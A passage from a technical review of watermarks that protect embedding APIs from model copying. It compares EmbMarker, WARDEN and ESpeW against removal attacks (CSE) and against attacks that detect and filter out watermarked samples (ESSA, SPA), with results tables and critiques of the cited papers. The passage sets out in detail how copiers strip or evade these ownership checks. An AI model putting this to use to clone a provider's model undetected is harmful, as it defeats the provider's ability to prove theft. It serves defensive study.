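| 50 | 0.45 (0.17) | 92.0% | 0.70 (0.03) | 75.7% | 0.30 (0.17) | 92.3% |
| 100 | −0.02 (0.83) | 90.6% | 0.24 (0.08) | 74.9% | −0.13 (0.34) | 91.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.47 (0.34) | 84.5% | −0.51 (0.34) | 69.8% | −0.06 (0.57) | 86.8% |

Shetty and colleagues settled on removing K = 50 directions as a balance, and later papers mostly kept that number. Five would have been enough on SST2, but on MIND and AG News the p-value was still below 0.005 after 25. Shetty and colleagues could see these test results when they chose K. A real copier would have to guess, because computing the results requires the trigger words and the target.

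The number of clusters matters more than Shetty and colleagues suggest. They say it plays no significant role, and Δcos did stay below 1% on SST2 and AG News with either 10 or 100 clusters. But the p-value was 0.001 on both datasets with 10 clusters and 0.0003 on AG News with 100, so a provider using the 0.005 threshold would have caught all three clones.

To check that the removed directions really contained the watermark, Shetty and colleagues tried to rebuild the target from them. They looked for the weights α_k that minimise

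‖e_t − (α_1 c_1 + … + α_K c_K)‖²

and then measured the cosine between the target and the rebuilt vector. With 50 directions it was above 99% on all four datasets. The attacker can't do this calculation, which requires the target, and so never learns which combination of the 50 directions is the secret one. That doesn't matter for the attack, because subtracting all 50 removes the combination as well.

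The 99% is less impressive than it looks. If ordinary embeddings have an average cosine of 0.83 to the target, their average direction alone rebuilds the target to at least 83%, with no watermark involved. Even a high cosine can leave substantial signal behind. If the rebuilt vector has a cosine of r to the target, the part of the target that survives the subtraction has length √(1 − r²). On AG News, five directions rebuilt the target to 98.0%, leaving a remainder of length 0.20, and Δcos was still 11.15%. With 50 directions, r was 99.91%, the remainder was 0.04 and Δcos fell to 0.30%.

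### Results on the four datasets

In their main experiment, Shetty and colleagues ran CSE with 20 groups and 50 directions against EmbMarker. The table shows Δcos in per cent, with the bound on the p-value in brackets where it is relevant to the attack. The last column gives results for innocent models that went through the same attack.

| Dataset | EmbMarker, no attack | EmbMarker after CSE | Innocent, no attack | Innocent after CSE |
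|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 3.56 (< 10⁻³) | 0.99 (> 0.04) | −0.18 | 0.19 (> 0.05) |
| MIND | 4.69 (< 10⁻⁶) | 0.55 (> 0.21) | −0.69 | 1.09 (> 0.08) |
| AG News | 12.76 (< 10⁻⁹) | 0.27 (> 0.22) | 0.56 | −2.14 (> 0.01) |
| Enron Spam | 5.93 (< 10⁻⁶) | 0.59 (> 0.62) | −0.38 | −1.28 (> 0.17) |

The test would not flag any of the four attacked clones as copies at the 0.005 threshold, but that doesn't mean the watermark is gone from all of them. The attack did worst on SST2, where the clone's Δcos of 0.99% is 1.17 points above that of the innocent model without an attack. The gap was 3.74 points before CSE, so nearly a third of the signal remained. On AG News, the clone scored lower than the unattacked innocent model, which looks like complete removal.

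When compared with the attacked innocent models, the clone is now below its baseline on MIND, but 2.4 points above it on AG News and 1.9 points above it on Enron Spam. Shetty and colleagues give a single value per dataset for these models, without a measure of spread, so it's impossible to tell whether gaps of this size are noise.

The outcome also varied with the size of the clone. Shetty and colleagues report that CSE worked for small, standard and large versions of BERT, but for the small clone on MIND they give a Δcos of 1.38% and a p-value only as "> 10⁻⁴", so the provider might still have detected the copy.

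### What later papers found

Two other groups repeated the attack on EmbMarker with 50 directions. Wang and colleagues (2024) also applied CSE to an innocent model, and *From Essence to Defense* (2025) used three runs per dataset.

| Dataset | Wang and colleagues: EmbMarker, no attack | EmbMarker after CSE | Innocent after CSE | *From Essence to Defense*: p after CSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 9.71 | 12.28 (> 0.01) | 2.49 (> 0.56) | > 0.03 |
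| MIND | 13.53 | 5.84 (> 0.11) | 3.43 (> 0.29) | > 0.03 |
| AG News | 13.15 | 14.43 (< 10⁻⁶) | −4.78 (> 0.04) | > 0.34 |
| Enron Spam | 9.75 | 11.00 (> 0.0002) | 0.50 (> 0.76) | < 10⁻³ |

All three groups agree that CSE brings the p-value above 0.005 on SST2 and MIND. They disagree on the other two datasets. Wang and colleagues still detected the watermark on AG News, where the original experiment showed the cleanest removal. *From Essence to Defense* reports that it was still detectable on Enron Spam. Wang and colleagues count Enron Spam as a success for the attack, but they report the p-value only as above 0.0002, so it could be below their own threshold of 0.001.

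In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the attack increased Δcos on three of the four datasets. The p-value still rose, presumably because the cosines had become more scattered. On SST2, the attacked clone's average Δcos was about ten points larger than the innocent model's after the same attack. It varied widely over repeated runs, with a spread of 5.22 points, but the watermark seems to have survived. A provider who sent more than the usual 20 texts of each kind might well have detected it.

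A difference in the ownership test probably explains much of the disagreement. Shetty and colleagues compare the clone's embeddings with the stored target embedding. After CSE, the clone has trained only on vectors orthogonal to the 50 removed directions, and the cosine between such a vector and the stored target is at most √(1 − r²), which is 0.04 on AG News. The cosines for all texts, with or without trigger words, then fall in a narrow band around zero, so Δcos must be small even if the clone still reacts to the triggers.

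Wang and colleagues instead keep the text that the target came from, send it to the suspect service and use the returned embedding in place of the stored vector. They made this change to handle copiers who rearrange the coordinates, but it also helps against CSE. If the clone has learned the attacked embeddings, the embedding it returns for the target text is roughly what was left of the target after the subtraction, rescaled to length 1. A remainder of length 0.04 becomes a full-length vector, and the test measures how close the trigger texts' embeddings are to that vector. Chen and colleagues also query the target text. No paper has yet compared the two versions of the test on the same clones, which would show how much of CSE's success depends on the provider using the stored vector.

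### The cost to the copier

The 50 removed directions are only about 3% of the 1,536 dimensions, but the embeddings have some of their largest components along them. The table shows classification accuracy in Shetty and colleagues' main experiment.

| Dataset | EmbMarker | EmbMarker after CSE | No watermark | No watermark, after CSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 93.1% | 90.5% | 93.4% | 87.0% |
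| MIND | 77.2% | 75.5% | 77.2% | 74.8% |
| AG News | 93.5% | 92.9% | 93.6% | 93.0% |
| Enron Spam | 94.6% | 95.6% | 94.7% | 95.5% |

Shetty and colleagues describe a loss of 1–2% as preserving the embeddings' utility. On SST2 the loss is closer to three points, and the share of wrongly classified reviews rises from 6.9% to 9.5%. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran CSE against four other watermarks in *RegionMarker*, and it also lowered accuracy on SST2, to between 85.7% and 89.1%.

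Copiers can't be sure that a provider uses a watermark, so some will run CSE on clean embeddings. When Shetty and colleagues tested this on SST2, accuracy fell to 87.0%, which roughly doubled the error rate, though they call the damage minor. Wang and colleagues measured a similar 86.4%. The attack does more harm when there is no watermark to remove, likely because of its selection step. Without a watermark, the flagged pairs are those whose similarity the provider's model captures and SBERT misses. Two film reviews with the same verdict on very different films might be one such pair. The attacker then subtracts what these texts have in common, which may be what makes the provider's model worth copying.

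Some of these tasks, such as Enron Spam, are weak tests of embedding quality. Accuracy on Enron Spam rose by about a point after CSE, with or without a watermark, and was still 94.7% after Wang and colleagues removed 1,000 directions from clean embeddings. Shetty and colleagues suggest that sorting emails into two classes needs only a few dimensions. None of these experiments tested whether an attacked clone can still rank search results.

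Shetty and colleagues also assumed that the provider and the copier use the same texts, to isolate the effect of the watermark. A serious competitor's collection would be far larger and more varied. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, so ten million texts in 20 equal groups would require about 2.5 trillion comparisons. The attacker would need to use many more groups or only a sample of the texts. More variety could help the attack, since the content of the flagged texts would cancel out better. It could also hurt, because SBERT and the provider's model would differ on more subjects, so more of the flagged pairs would be unrelated to the watermark.

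## Spreading the watermark over many directions or positions: WARDEN and ESpeW against the same attack

CSE works because the watermark it attacks mixes the same target embedding into the embedding of every text that contains a trigger word. Two watermark designs try to avoid giving the attacker that shared direction. WARDEN, by Shetty and colleagues, uses several targets, so an attacker has to remove all of them. ESpeW (embedding-specific watermark), by Wang and colleagues, keeps a single target but copies only part of it into each embedding, and that part varies from text to text.

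### Several targets in WARDEN

The provider divides the trigger words at random into R groups and gives each group its own secret target, e_1 to e_R. For each group it computes a weight Q_r from the number of that group's trigger words in the text, as EmbMarker does for its single trigger set. It then returns

e_p = Norm[(1 − Q_1 − … − Q_R) e_o + Q_1 e_1 + … + Q_R e_R]

where Norm stretches the vector back to length 1. A text with one trigger word from group 1 and one from group 3 gets 0.5 e_o + 0.25 e_1 + 0.25 e_3 before this last step. Splitting a fixed set of trigger words doesn't change how many texts carry a watermark. But each target appears in only about one in R of them, so the clone has fewer examples from which to learn it.

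The provider runs the ownership test separately for each target, using test texts made of the trigger words assigned to that target, and keeps the largest Δcos and the smallest p-value. If 20 trigger words are split into four groups, each group has five words, which allow only five different sets of four, so the provider has to reorder or repeat words to get 20 test texts. Shetty and colleagues used 50 trigger words when they tried ten targets.

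Shetty explains that the defence works because CSE removes only the strongest shared directions. A target that appears in fewer of the flagged embeddings is a weaker direction, so it ranks lower. But an attacker who removes 50 directions could easily include all four or five targets among them. WARDEN helps only if the attack leaves enough of at least one target behind.

The plain version of WARDEN also does little to hide the watermarked pairs. Suppose all texts and targets have a cosine of 0.70 to one another, and two texts contain one trigger word each. The cosine between the returned embeddings is 0.81 if both words belong to the same group, and still 0.79 if they belong to different groups, because the targets are similar to each other and shift both embeddings in similar directions.

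For this reason the orthogonal variant looks more promising. Here the provider puts the targets through the Gram–Schmidt process, which subtracts from each target its components along the earlier ones and restores its length. The second target, for example, becomes

e_2′ = Norm[e_2 − (e_1 · e_2) e_1]

and all the resulting targets are at right angles to one another. In the example, the cosine between a text with a group 1 trigger and a text with a group 2 trigger is now only 0.72, close to the original 0.70.

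Using e_2′ also strengthens the signal. One trigger word raises an ordinary text's cosine to e_2′ from 0.29 to 0.55, compared with a rise from 0.70 to 0.82 for the unmodified target. However, it also changes the customer's embedding more, leaving it with a cosine of 0.96 to the original instead of 0.98. Shetty and colleagues found stronger detection with orthogonal targets, both with and without CSE.

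### The cost of taking the best of several tests

Shetty and colleagues call their rule conservative because a single target is enough to establish copying. The rule is cautious only from the provider's point of view, since each additional target adds another chance of falsely accusing an innocent rival.

Suppose each test wrongly flags an innocent model with probability 0.005, and the tests are independent. The probability that at least one of R tests does so is

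1 − (1 − 0.005)^R

which is 2.0% for four targets and 4.9% for ten. (With 20 texts a side the figures are slightly lower, 1.6% and 3.9%, because the largest possible p-value below 0.005 is 0.0040.) WARDEN's tests are not quite independent, since they share the same ordinary texts and the targets may be similar. Whatever the dependence, the probability can't exceed R × 0.005, so the upper limits are 2% and 5%.

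The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Four targets then require a p-value below 0.00125, and ten require one below 0.0005. The provider needs only slightly stronger evidence to meet these thresholds. With 20 texts in each set, the largest gap between the two sets' shares has to be 12/20 for four targets and 13/20 for ten, compared with 11/20 for a single target.

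The correction assumes that each p-value is accurate. But trigger words can happen to be close in meaning to a target, and this becomes more likely with more targets. When Shetty and colleagues applied WARDEN's test with many targets to models without a watermark, the p-value produced false positives, which they attributed to this similarity in meaning. They advise providers to choose the number of targets after a preliminary study and to check Δcos as well, which stayed reliable in their experiments.

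But Δcos needs the same care, because WARDEN reports the largest of R values. Even if each value for an innocent model varies randomly around zero, the largest of ten will usually be positive. This selection may explain part of the improvement that Shetty and colleagues found with more targets.

### WARDEN under attack

Shetty and colleagues reported in 2024 that WARDEN withstood CSE, and that using more targets made it more resistant. As the number of targets grew, the attacker's 50 directions captured less of the best-hidden target. They also acknowledged that removing more directions defeats WARDEN in some settings, though this lowers accuracy considerably, and that an attacker who knows all the targets can subtract them.

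Four other groups have since repeated the attack with 50 directions. The table gives Δcos in per cent, with the reported p-value or its bound in brackets. The last column contains p-values only.

| Dataset | Wang and colleagues | Fei and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | *From Essence to Defense* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 6.38 (> 0.08) | 0.05 (about 0.1) | 1.16 (< 0.02) | < 10⁻⁴ |
| MIND | 3.91 (> 0.33) | −0.02 (about 0.1) | 5.57 (< 10⁻⁵) | < 10⁻⁴ |
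| AG News | 2.40 (> 0.30) | 0.93 (about 0.1) | 0.33 (> 0.27) | < 10⁻² |
| Enron Spam | −1.39 (> 0.57) | 0.94 (about 0.1) | 1.47 (> 0.05) | < 10⁻² |

CSE defeated WARDEN on every dataset in tests by both Wang and colleagues and by Fei and colleagues. Yang and colleagues still detected the watermark on two datasets and *From Essence to Defense* on all four, but both count any p-value below 0.05 as a detection. That threshold is very lenient because WARDEN takes the best of several tests. It allows a false-alarm rate of up to 10% with the two targets Yang and colleagues used, and up to 20% with the four in *From Essence to Defense*. At a threshold of 0.005, with or without the correction for multiple tests, only three of the sixteen attacked clones certainly count as copies: the MIND clones from Yang and colleagues and from *From Essence to Defense*, and the latter's SST2 clone. Yang and colleagues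 nevertheless list WARDEN as resistant to CSE in their overview of defences.

The number of targets doesn't explain the disagreement, since Wang and colleagues used five and got the weakest results of the three groups just compared. They also gave each target its own 20 trigger words, 100 in all, instead of splitting a single set among the targets as the original design does, so they altered many more embeddings. They trained the clone for ten passes through the texts, compared with three in *From Essence to Defense*. Fei and colleagues used only samples of the four datasets to save on API fees.

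Wang and colleagues' result on AG News suggests that their version of WARDEN was not working properly. The watermark was not detected even before any attack, with a Δcos of −6.24% and a p-value above 0.0083. If they kept the largest of five gaps, as WARDEN's rule requires, then the trigger texts were on average farther from all five targets than ordinary texts. The other groups detected the unattacked watermark on AG News with p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less. One possible cause is that with 100 trigger words, many of the longer texts contained words from several groups, and the clone learned a mixture of targets. AG News is therefore a poor test of CSE in their experiment, but this doesn't affect the other three datasets, where WARDEN gave a strong signal before the attack and lost it afterwards.

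WARDEN is therefore harder to remove than EmbMarker in some experiments, but a provider can't rely on it. The attack does make the copied embeddings less useful. In three of the four studies, CSE lowered accuracy on SST2 from at least 93.2% to between 88.3% and 89.9%.

### A different fragment for each text in ESpeW

ESpeW replaces some of an embedding's coordinates with those of the target and leaves the rest alone. If the text contains a trigger word, the provider finds the coordinates of e_o with the smallest absolute values, up to a fixed share α of all coordinates. It records them in a mask M, which is 1 at these positions and 0 elsewhere, and returns

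e_p = Norm[(1 − M) * e_o + M * e_t]

where * multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. With the default share of 20%, ESpeW overwrites 307 of 1,536 numbers. Unlike in EmbMarker, a second trigger word changes nothing, because one is enough to apply the full watermark.

With five-dimensional embeddings and a share of 40%, ESpeW replaces two coordinates of each embedding with the values at the same positions in the target, here (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6). The original embedding (0.8, 0.1, 0.5, −0.1, 0.3) is smallest in positions 2 and 4 and becomes (0.8, **0.4**, 0.5, **0.4**, 0.3) before normalisation. A second text with the embedding (0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.8, 0.1) becomes (**0.4**, 0.5, 0.3, 0.8, **0.6**). Both embeddings now contain part of the target, but they share no replaced position.

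In practice the fragments overlap somewhat. If the positions were random, two watermarked embeddings would share about a fifth of their replaced coordinates at α = 20%, or 61 of 307. At 50% they would share half, and at 100% every watermarked embedding would equal the target. So α has to stay low for the watermark to resist CSE.

The share can't be too low either, or the clone doesn't learn the watermark. When there was no attack, Wang and colleagues measured a p-value of 0.34 at a share of 5%, 0.0040 at 10% and 10⁻⁶ at 15%. They give 15% as the minimum on all four datasets. In plots, watermarked embeddings were indistinguishable from the rest up to a share of 35%.

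Overwriting the smallest coordinates changes an embedding little. When 20% of the coordinates were replaced, the returned embedding had an average cosine of about 0.99 to the original, so the replaced numbers account for only about 2% of the vector's squared length. The cosines of watermarked embeddings to the target overlap heavily with those of ordinary embeddings, so even a copier who learned the secret target could not pick out the watermarked samples by setting a threshold.

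However, finding the smallest coordinates in NV-Embed-v2's embeddings, which have 4,096 coordinates, added 27% to the model's own running time. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested random positions, which added less than 1%. They derive the positions from a hash of the original embedding, a value computed from its digits by a fixed rule, so that a customer who sends the same text twice gets the same embedding. Otherwise the customer could compare the two embeddings to find which coordinates the provider had changed.

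Random positions gave a stronger signal after CSE, most clearly on AG News, where Δcos was 53% instead of 22%. This is probably because the smallest coordinates tend to be in similar places in similar texts, so randomly placed fragments overlap less. Cosine similarity to the original embedding fell only slightly, from 0.993 to 0.990.

### Removing between 1 and 1,000 directions

Wang and colleagues ran CSE at four strengths against all three watermarks and against an innocent model. The table gives their results on SST2, with Δcos in per cent, the bound on the p-value in brackets, and classification accuracy in the last two columns. K is the number of removed directions.

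| K | EmbMarker | WARDEN | ESpeW | Innocent | Accuracy, ESpeW | Accuracy, innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.71 (< 10⁻¹¹) | 12.18 (< 10⁻¹¹) | 6.46 (< 10⁻¹⁰) | −0.53 (> 0.16) | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| 1 | 85.20 (< 10⁻¹¹) | 84.56 (< 10⁻¹¹) | 51.57 (< 10⁻¹¹) | 0.11 (> 0.70) | 93.2% | 92.9% |
| 50 | 12.28 (> 0.01) | 6.38 (> 0.08) | 65.11 (< 10⁻¹¹) | 2.49 (> 0.56) | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| 100 | 12.66 (> 0.01) | 4.76 (> 0.17) | 64.46 (< 10⁻¹¹) | 2.40 (> 0.45) | 84.7% | 85.2% |
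| 1,000 | −2.52 (> 0.35) | 5.98 (> 0.22) | 49.38 (< 10⁻¹¹) | −1.52 (> 0.68) | 73.6% | 75.9% |

ESpeW's p-value stayed at the lowest value possible with 20 texts per side, even after the attacker removed 1,000 of the 1,536 directions. The provider could also detect the watermark at every attack strength on the other three datasets. The weakest result, on AG News with 100 directions removed, was still a p-value below 10⁻⁵.

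The drop in accuracy comes mainly from removing 1,000 directions, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without a watermark and to 73.6% with one. Wang and colleagues, however, count the drop to 73.6% as further evidence for their watermark, because the attack ruins the embeddings without removing the watermark.

Accuracy is more informative at K = 50, where the EmbMarker clone kept 90.5% while the ESpeW clone fell to 86.7%, practically the same as the innocent model. The attack's selection step seems to find little more in ESpeW embeddings than it would in clean ones, so the attacker subtracts useful content instead.

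There is little independent evidence that ESpeW survives CSE. Yang and colleagues report that it does on all four datasets, but their averages and spreads match those of Wang and colleagues to the second decimal place, so their result doesn't count as a separate test. *From Essence to Defense* reports instead that CSE raised ESpeW's p-value above 0.34 on SST2 and AG News and above 0.03 on MIND, leaving it below 0.01 only on Enron Spam. But that experiment used a share of 50%, while Wang and colleagues use 20% and warn that large shares fail against CSE. The larger share also distorted the embeddings more, lowering their average cosine similarity to the originals to between 0.92 and 0.93. The failure confirms that the share matters, but it is weak evidence about how ESpeW performs at its intended setting.

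ESpeW also has a weakness that CSE doesn't exploit. Whenever it overwrites a given coordinate, it writes the same number there, apart from a slight rescaling, so that number should occur unusually often. Wang and colleagues' attack targets such common values. The p-value was still 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ when the attack had lowered the embeddings' cosine similarity with the clean originals to 0.83. It rose to 0.0011 at a similarity of 0.65 and to 0.034 at 0.55, by which point the embeddings had lost much of their original content.

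A more capable attack might do less damage. *HaloMark* (2026) adapted ESpeW's design to mark stored vectors and document their origin. Detection began at an AUC of only about 71%. It survived an attack based on a single direction but fell to about 55%, close to guessing, under a stronger one. *HaloMark* attributes this to the lack of a nonce, a fresh random number for each vector. In ESpeW, the original embedding alone determines the watermarked positions, so an attacker with enough examples may be able to learn the rule. The experiment didn't include a cloned model, so it only suggests that ownership tests could be vulnerable too.

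### Why a weak attack can raise the cosine gap

EmbMarker's Δcos jumps to 85.20% after the removal of one direction because, as Wang and colleagues explain, the strongest shared direction is mostly unrelated to the watermark. A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that every embedding, including the target, has the same component a along a common direction, and that the attacker removes this direction and restores each vector's length. A cosine c to the target then becomes

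c′ = (c − a²) / (1 − a²)

If a² is 0.83, an ordinary text's cosine drops from 0.83 to 0, while a trigger text's cosine drops only from 0.93 to 0.59. The gap grows from 0.10 to 0.59. The model multiplies every gap by 1 / (1 − a²), which is about 5.9 here. On SST2, the measured gap grew by a factor of between seven and nine for the three watermarks. The clone may also learn the watermark better, because it trains on the modified embeddings, in which the watermark makes up a larger part of each vector.

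The size of the increase depends on where the ownership test gets its target. Wang and colleagues get it by querying the suspect service, so the target has lost the common direction too. If the provider uses its stored target instead, the gap in the model grows by a factor of only 1 / √(1 − a²), or about 2.4. This fits the smaller rise that Shetty and colleagues saw with a stored target on MIND, where Δcos was 4.69% without an attack and 7.06% in a separate run with five directions removed.

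Wang and colleagues also conclude that ESpeW becomes easier to detect as CSE gets stronger. They base this on the ratio of the average cosine of trigger texts to that of ordinary texts.

| K | Ordinary texts | Trigger texts | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.826 | 0.941 | 1.14 | 0.114 |
| 1 | 0.062 | 0.722 | 11.65 | 0.660 |
| 50 | 0.054 | 0.672 | 12.46 | 0.618 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.410 | 18.12 | 0.387 |

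The ratio keeps growing, but mainly because the cosine of ordinary texts approaches zero, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a large result even when the watermark is weak. The difference, Δcos, is largest after one direction is removed and then shrinks, which means that light removal makes the watermark easier to detect before further removal gradually weakens it.

A Δcos measured after an attack is therefore on a different scale from one measured before it. On SST2, removing 50 directions raised EmbMarker's Δcos slightly, but the spread of the innocent model's Δcos over repeated runs also grew, from 0.14 to 1.86 points. The EmbMarker clone's Δcos was about ten points above the innocent model's both before and after the attack. That gap was more than 70 times the innocent model's spread before the attack and only about five times afterwards, so the higher Δcos does not indicate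 a stronger watermark.

The same change of scale can lead to false accusations. After CSE with 50 directions, Wang and colleagues' innocent clones had an average Δcos of 2.49% on SST2 and 3.43% on MIND. A provider who relied on Δcos alone would accuse both, even at their strictest threshold of 1.09%.

The p-value and the AUC are safer than Δcos for comparing attacks because they depend only on the order of the cosines. In the simple model, removing the common direction stretches the scale of the cosines without changing their order, so neither measure would change. But both reach their limit once the cosines are fully separated, so comparing two strong watermarks requires Δcos, measured against innocent models that have gone through the same attack.

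## Detecting watermarked samples and leaving them out of training: ESSA and SPA

CSE alters every embedding the copier has collected, which lowers accuracy. Other attacks leave the embeddings unchanged. The copier tries to identify the watermarked ones, discards them and trains the clone on the rest. If few enough watermarked samples remain, the clone never learns to link the trigger words to the target embedding. EmbMarker and WARDEN are vulnerable to this because they watermark only a minority of texts, between 3% and 13% in the experiments below.

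### Testing single words with ESSA

Zuopeng Yang and colleagues (2024) presented the Embedding Similarity Shift Attack (ESSA) in *Defending against similarity shift attack for EaaS via adaptive multi-target watermarking*. According to Fei and colleagues, the copier appends one token to a text and uses the resulting change in the embedding to judge whether the token is a trigger.

Adding an ordinary word to a text changes the embedding only through the word's meaning, while a trigger word also pulls the embedding towards the target. The pull is small: for a text with a cosine of 0.70 to the target, adding one trigger word lowers the cosine between the embeddings before and after to about 0.98. An unusual word that isn't a trigger could easily do the same, so one comparison is weak evidence.

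ESSA still worked against EmbMarker when Fei and colleagues tested it, raising the p-value from between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻¹ on three datasets and 10⁻² on AG News. It failed against WARDEN, where every p-value stayed at 10⁻⁶ or below. The WARDEN results for SST2 and Enron Spam are identical, including the accuracy, so one of them is probably a copying error. The failure against WARDEN fits the defence that Zuopeng Yang and colleagues proposed in the same paper, which also replaces the single target with several.

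### Why a watermarked embedding moves less

The Semantic Perturbation Attack (SPA), which Fei and colleagues published in its final form in 2025, tests whole texts instead of single words. It exploits the fact that the vector the provider mixes in as a watermark doesn't depend on what the text means, a property they call semantic independence. If "day" is a trigger word, the provider mixes the same target embedding, at the same weight, into the embeddings of "Happy day" and "Sad day".

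Suppose the copier appends an unrelated passage to a text that contains a trigger word. The original embedding changes with the meaning, but the trigger word is still there, so the target's share of the mixture stays the same. A watermarked embedding should therefore move less than a clean one.

Suppose the embeddings are two-dimensional and the target is (0, 1). A text has the original embedding (0.6, 0.8), which becomes (−0.6, 0.8) after the copier appends a passage. If the text has no trigger word, the copier sees these two embeddings, and the cosine between them is 0.28, an angle of 74°. With one trigger word, EmbMarker gives the target a weight of 0.25, and the mixtures are (0.45, 0.85) and (−0.45, 0.85). The cosine between them is 0.56, an angle of 56°.

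The same calculation works in any number of dimensions. Let c be the cosine between the original embeddings of the text with and without the passage, and let both have a cosine of s to the target. Subtracting one mixture from the other cancels the target and leaves the original difference, scaled by 1 − Q. Both mixtures also have the same length, so after normalisation

1 − c′ = (1 − c) × (1 − Q)² / [(1 − Q)² + Q² + 2Q(1 − Q)s]

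where c′ is the cosine that the copier observes. With s = 0.83, the average that Wang and colleagues measured for ordinary texts, one trigger word multiplies 1 − c by 0.60 and two multiply it by 0.27. With four, the embedding doesn't move at all.

The formula also shows why unrelated passages help. If the passage barely changes the meaning and c is 0.90, a trigger word raises the cosine only to 0.94, an increase that normal differences between texts could easily hide. If an unrelated passage brings c down to 0.70, the trigger raises the cosine to 0.82.

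Mixing in a constant vector can move two embeddings apart. If the target pointed away from both embeddings, mixing it in would shorten them and widen the angle between them. With one trigger word, this happens only when s is below −0.17, far from the values real embeddings have.

### Choosing the added text and scoring the movement

Replacing words inside a text could remove its trigger words, so SPA only appends text. Fei and colleagues found that real text moves an embedding further than random tokens of the same length. They then appended samples from the same dataset with a different label, which visibly separated watermarked from clean samples on Enron Spam and MIND, but worked less well on SST2 and AG News.

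The final attack uses a small helper model, Sentence-BERT (22.7 million parameters), to choose the passages. The copier uses it to embed its own texts and a pool of one million WikiText entries, then picks the ten entries with the lowest cosine similarity to each text. For 5,000 texts, this takes about a million embeddings, whereas embedding every text joined to every entry would take five billion.

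The helper doesn't need to resemble the provider's model closely. Fei and colleagues compared how several local models rank texts by similarity with how OpenAI's model ranks them. For the smallest local model, the rank correlation was between 0.40 and 0.54, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They call this correlation strong, though "moderate" would be fairer. It is apparently high enough for the helper to find a passage on a different subject.

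The copier then has eleven embeddings for each text, one for the text alone and ten with added passages. Fei and colleagues tried three tightness scores. The first two are the average cosine and the average distance between the original embedding and the other ten. The third, the PCA score, uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which the embeddings vary most, then sums the variances along the leading ones, so a low value means a tight group. In the two-dimensional example, the variance is 0.36 for the clean pair and 0.22 for the watermarked pair.

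Fei and colleagues compared the scores using the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 when every watermarked sample ranks ahead of every clean one. Random ranking gives roughly the share of watermarked samples, here 0.03 to 0.13. On SST2, the average cosine reached 0.89 against EmbMarker but only 0.62 against WARDEN, while the PCA score reached 0.92 and 0.90. The PCA score was less stable on MIND, where it fell from 1.00 to 0.80, but the average cosine fell much further, to 0.50.

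*Your Fixed Watermark is Fragile* (Fei, Yi and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the SPA paper, suggests that WARDEN's orthogonal targets interfere with simple distances. The formula supports this. An ordinary text might have a cosine of only 0.29 to an orthogonal target, in which case one trigger word multiplies 1 − c by 0.77 instead of 0.60, and the watermarked embedding moves almost as much as a clean one. The PCA score may work better because it also uses the distances among the ten altered versions, whereas the average cosine uses only their distances to the original.

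An added passage can itself contain a trigger word, which disturbs the comparison. Fei and colleagues say this is rare and use ten passages to limit its effect. It may be more common than they suggest, since 22% of 50-word passages contain a trigger word in Shetty's simplified model.

### Where to put the cut-off

The copier doesn't know which samples carry a watermark, so it has to choose the cut-off from the scores alone. Fei and colleagues plot how often each score occurs. They expect a large peak for clean texts and a smaller one, at low PCA scores, for watermarked texts. The copier sets the cut-off at the lowest point between the peaks and deletes every sample that scores below it.

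This step is sensitive to the choice of cut-off. On SST2 with EmbMarker, the chosen cut-off identified 95.7% of the watermarked samples and discarded 2.3% of the clean ones. A cut-off 10% lower would have identified only 74.4% of the watermarked samples, and one 20% higher would have discarded 20.6% of the clean ones.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the cut-off is a weaker part of the attack than the score. Fei and colleagues took 100 watermarked and 100 clean samples and varied the size of the passage pool from 1,000 to a million entries. The PCA score ranked the samples almost perfectly each time, with an AUPRC of at least 0.95. Yet the attack deleted only 51% to 57% of the watermarked samples, and no clean ones. The cut-off was evidently too strict for a set in which half the samples were watermarked.

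### How many watermarked samples SPA finds

Fei and colleagues drew 5,000 training texts and 500 test texts from each of the four usual datasets. They made up for the smaller training sets by training for 10 to 75 passes instead of three.

In the table, the true positive rate is the share of watermarked samples that SPA deleted, and the false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it deleted. Precision is the share of deleted samples that had a watermark. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

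| Dataset and watermark | Watermarked samples | Found (true positive rate) | Clean samples lost (false positive rate) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, EmbMarker | 347 | 332 (95.7%) | 107 (2.3%) | 75.6% |
| SST2, WARDEN | 347 | 332 (95.7%) | 105 (2.3%) | 76.0% |
| MIND, EmbMarker | 152 | 152 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 100% |
| MIND, WARDEN | 152 | 128 (84.2%) | 60 (1.2%) | 68.1% |
| AG News, EmbMarker | 637 | 622 (97.6%) | 856 (19.6%) | 42.1% |
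| AG News, WARDEN | 637 | 617 (96.9%) | 881 (20.2%) | 41.2% |
| Enron Spam, EmbMarker | 564 | 516 (91.5%) | 56 (1.3%) | 90.2% |
| Enron Spam, WARDEN | 564 | 524 (92.9%) | 95 (2.1%) | 84.7% |

Fei and colleagues report a success rate of almost 95% to 100%, but three of the eight results are below that range, and the result for WARDEN on MIND is well below it.

On AG News, most of the deleted samples were clean, and the copier lost about 30% of its data. Text length may be the cause. An added passage makes up a smaller part of a long text, so the embedding moves less even without a watermark, and more clean texts fall below the cut-off.

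### The ownership test after filtering

The next table gives Δcos in per cent for clones trained on the remaining samples, with the p-value in brackets. Fei and colleagues report p-values only as powers of ten. "Random" is the same attack with randomly chosen passages.

| Dataset | EmbMarker, no attack | Random | SPA | WARDEN, no attack | Random | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2.37 (10⁻⁵) | 0.25 (10⁻¹) | 0.17 (10⁻¹) | 6.47 (10⁻⁶) | −1.75 (10⁻⁴) | −1.08 (10⁻²) |
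| MIND | 5.64 (10⁻⁶) | −0.32 (10⁻¹) | −0.33 (10⁻¹) | 9.26 (10⁻⁶) | 2.48 (10⁻²) | 2.80 (10⁻²) |
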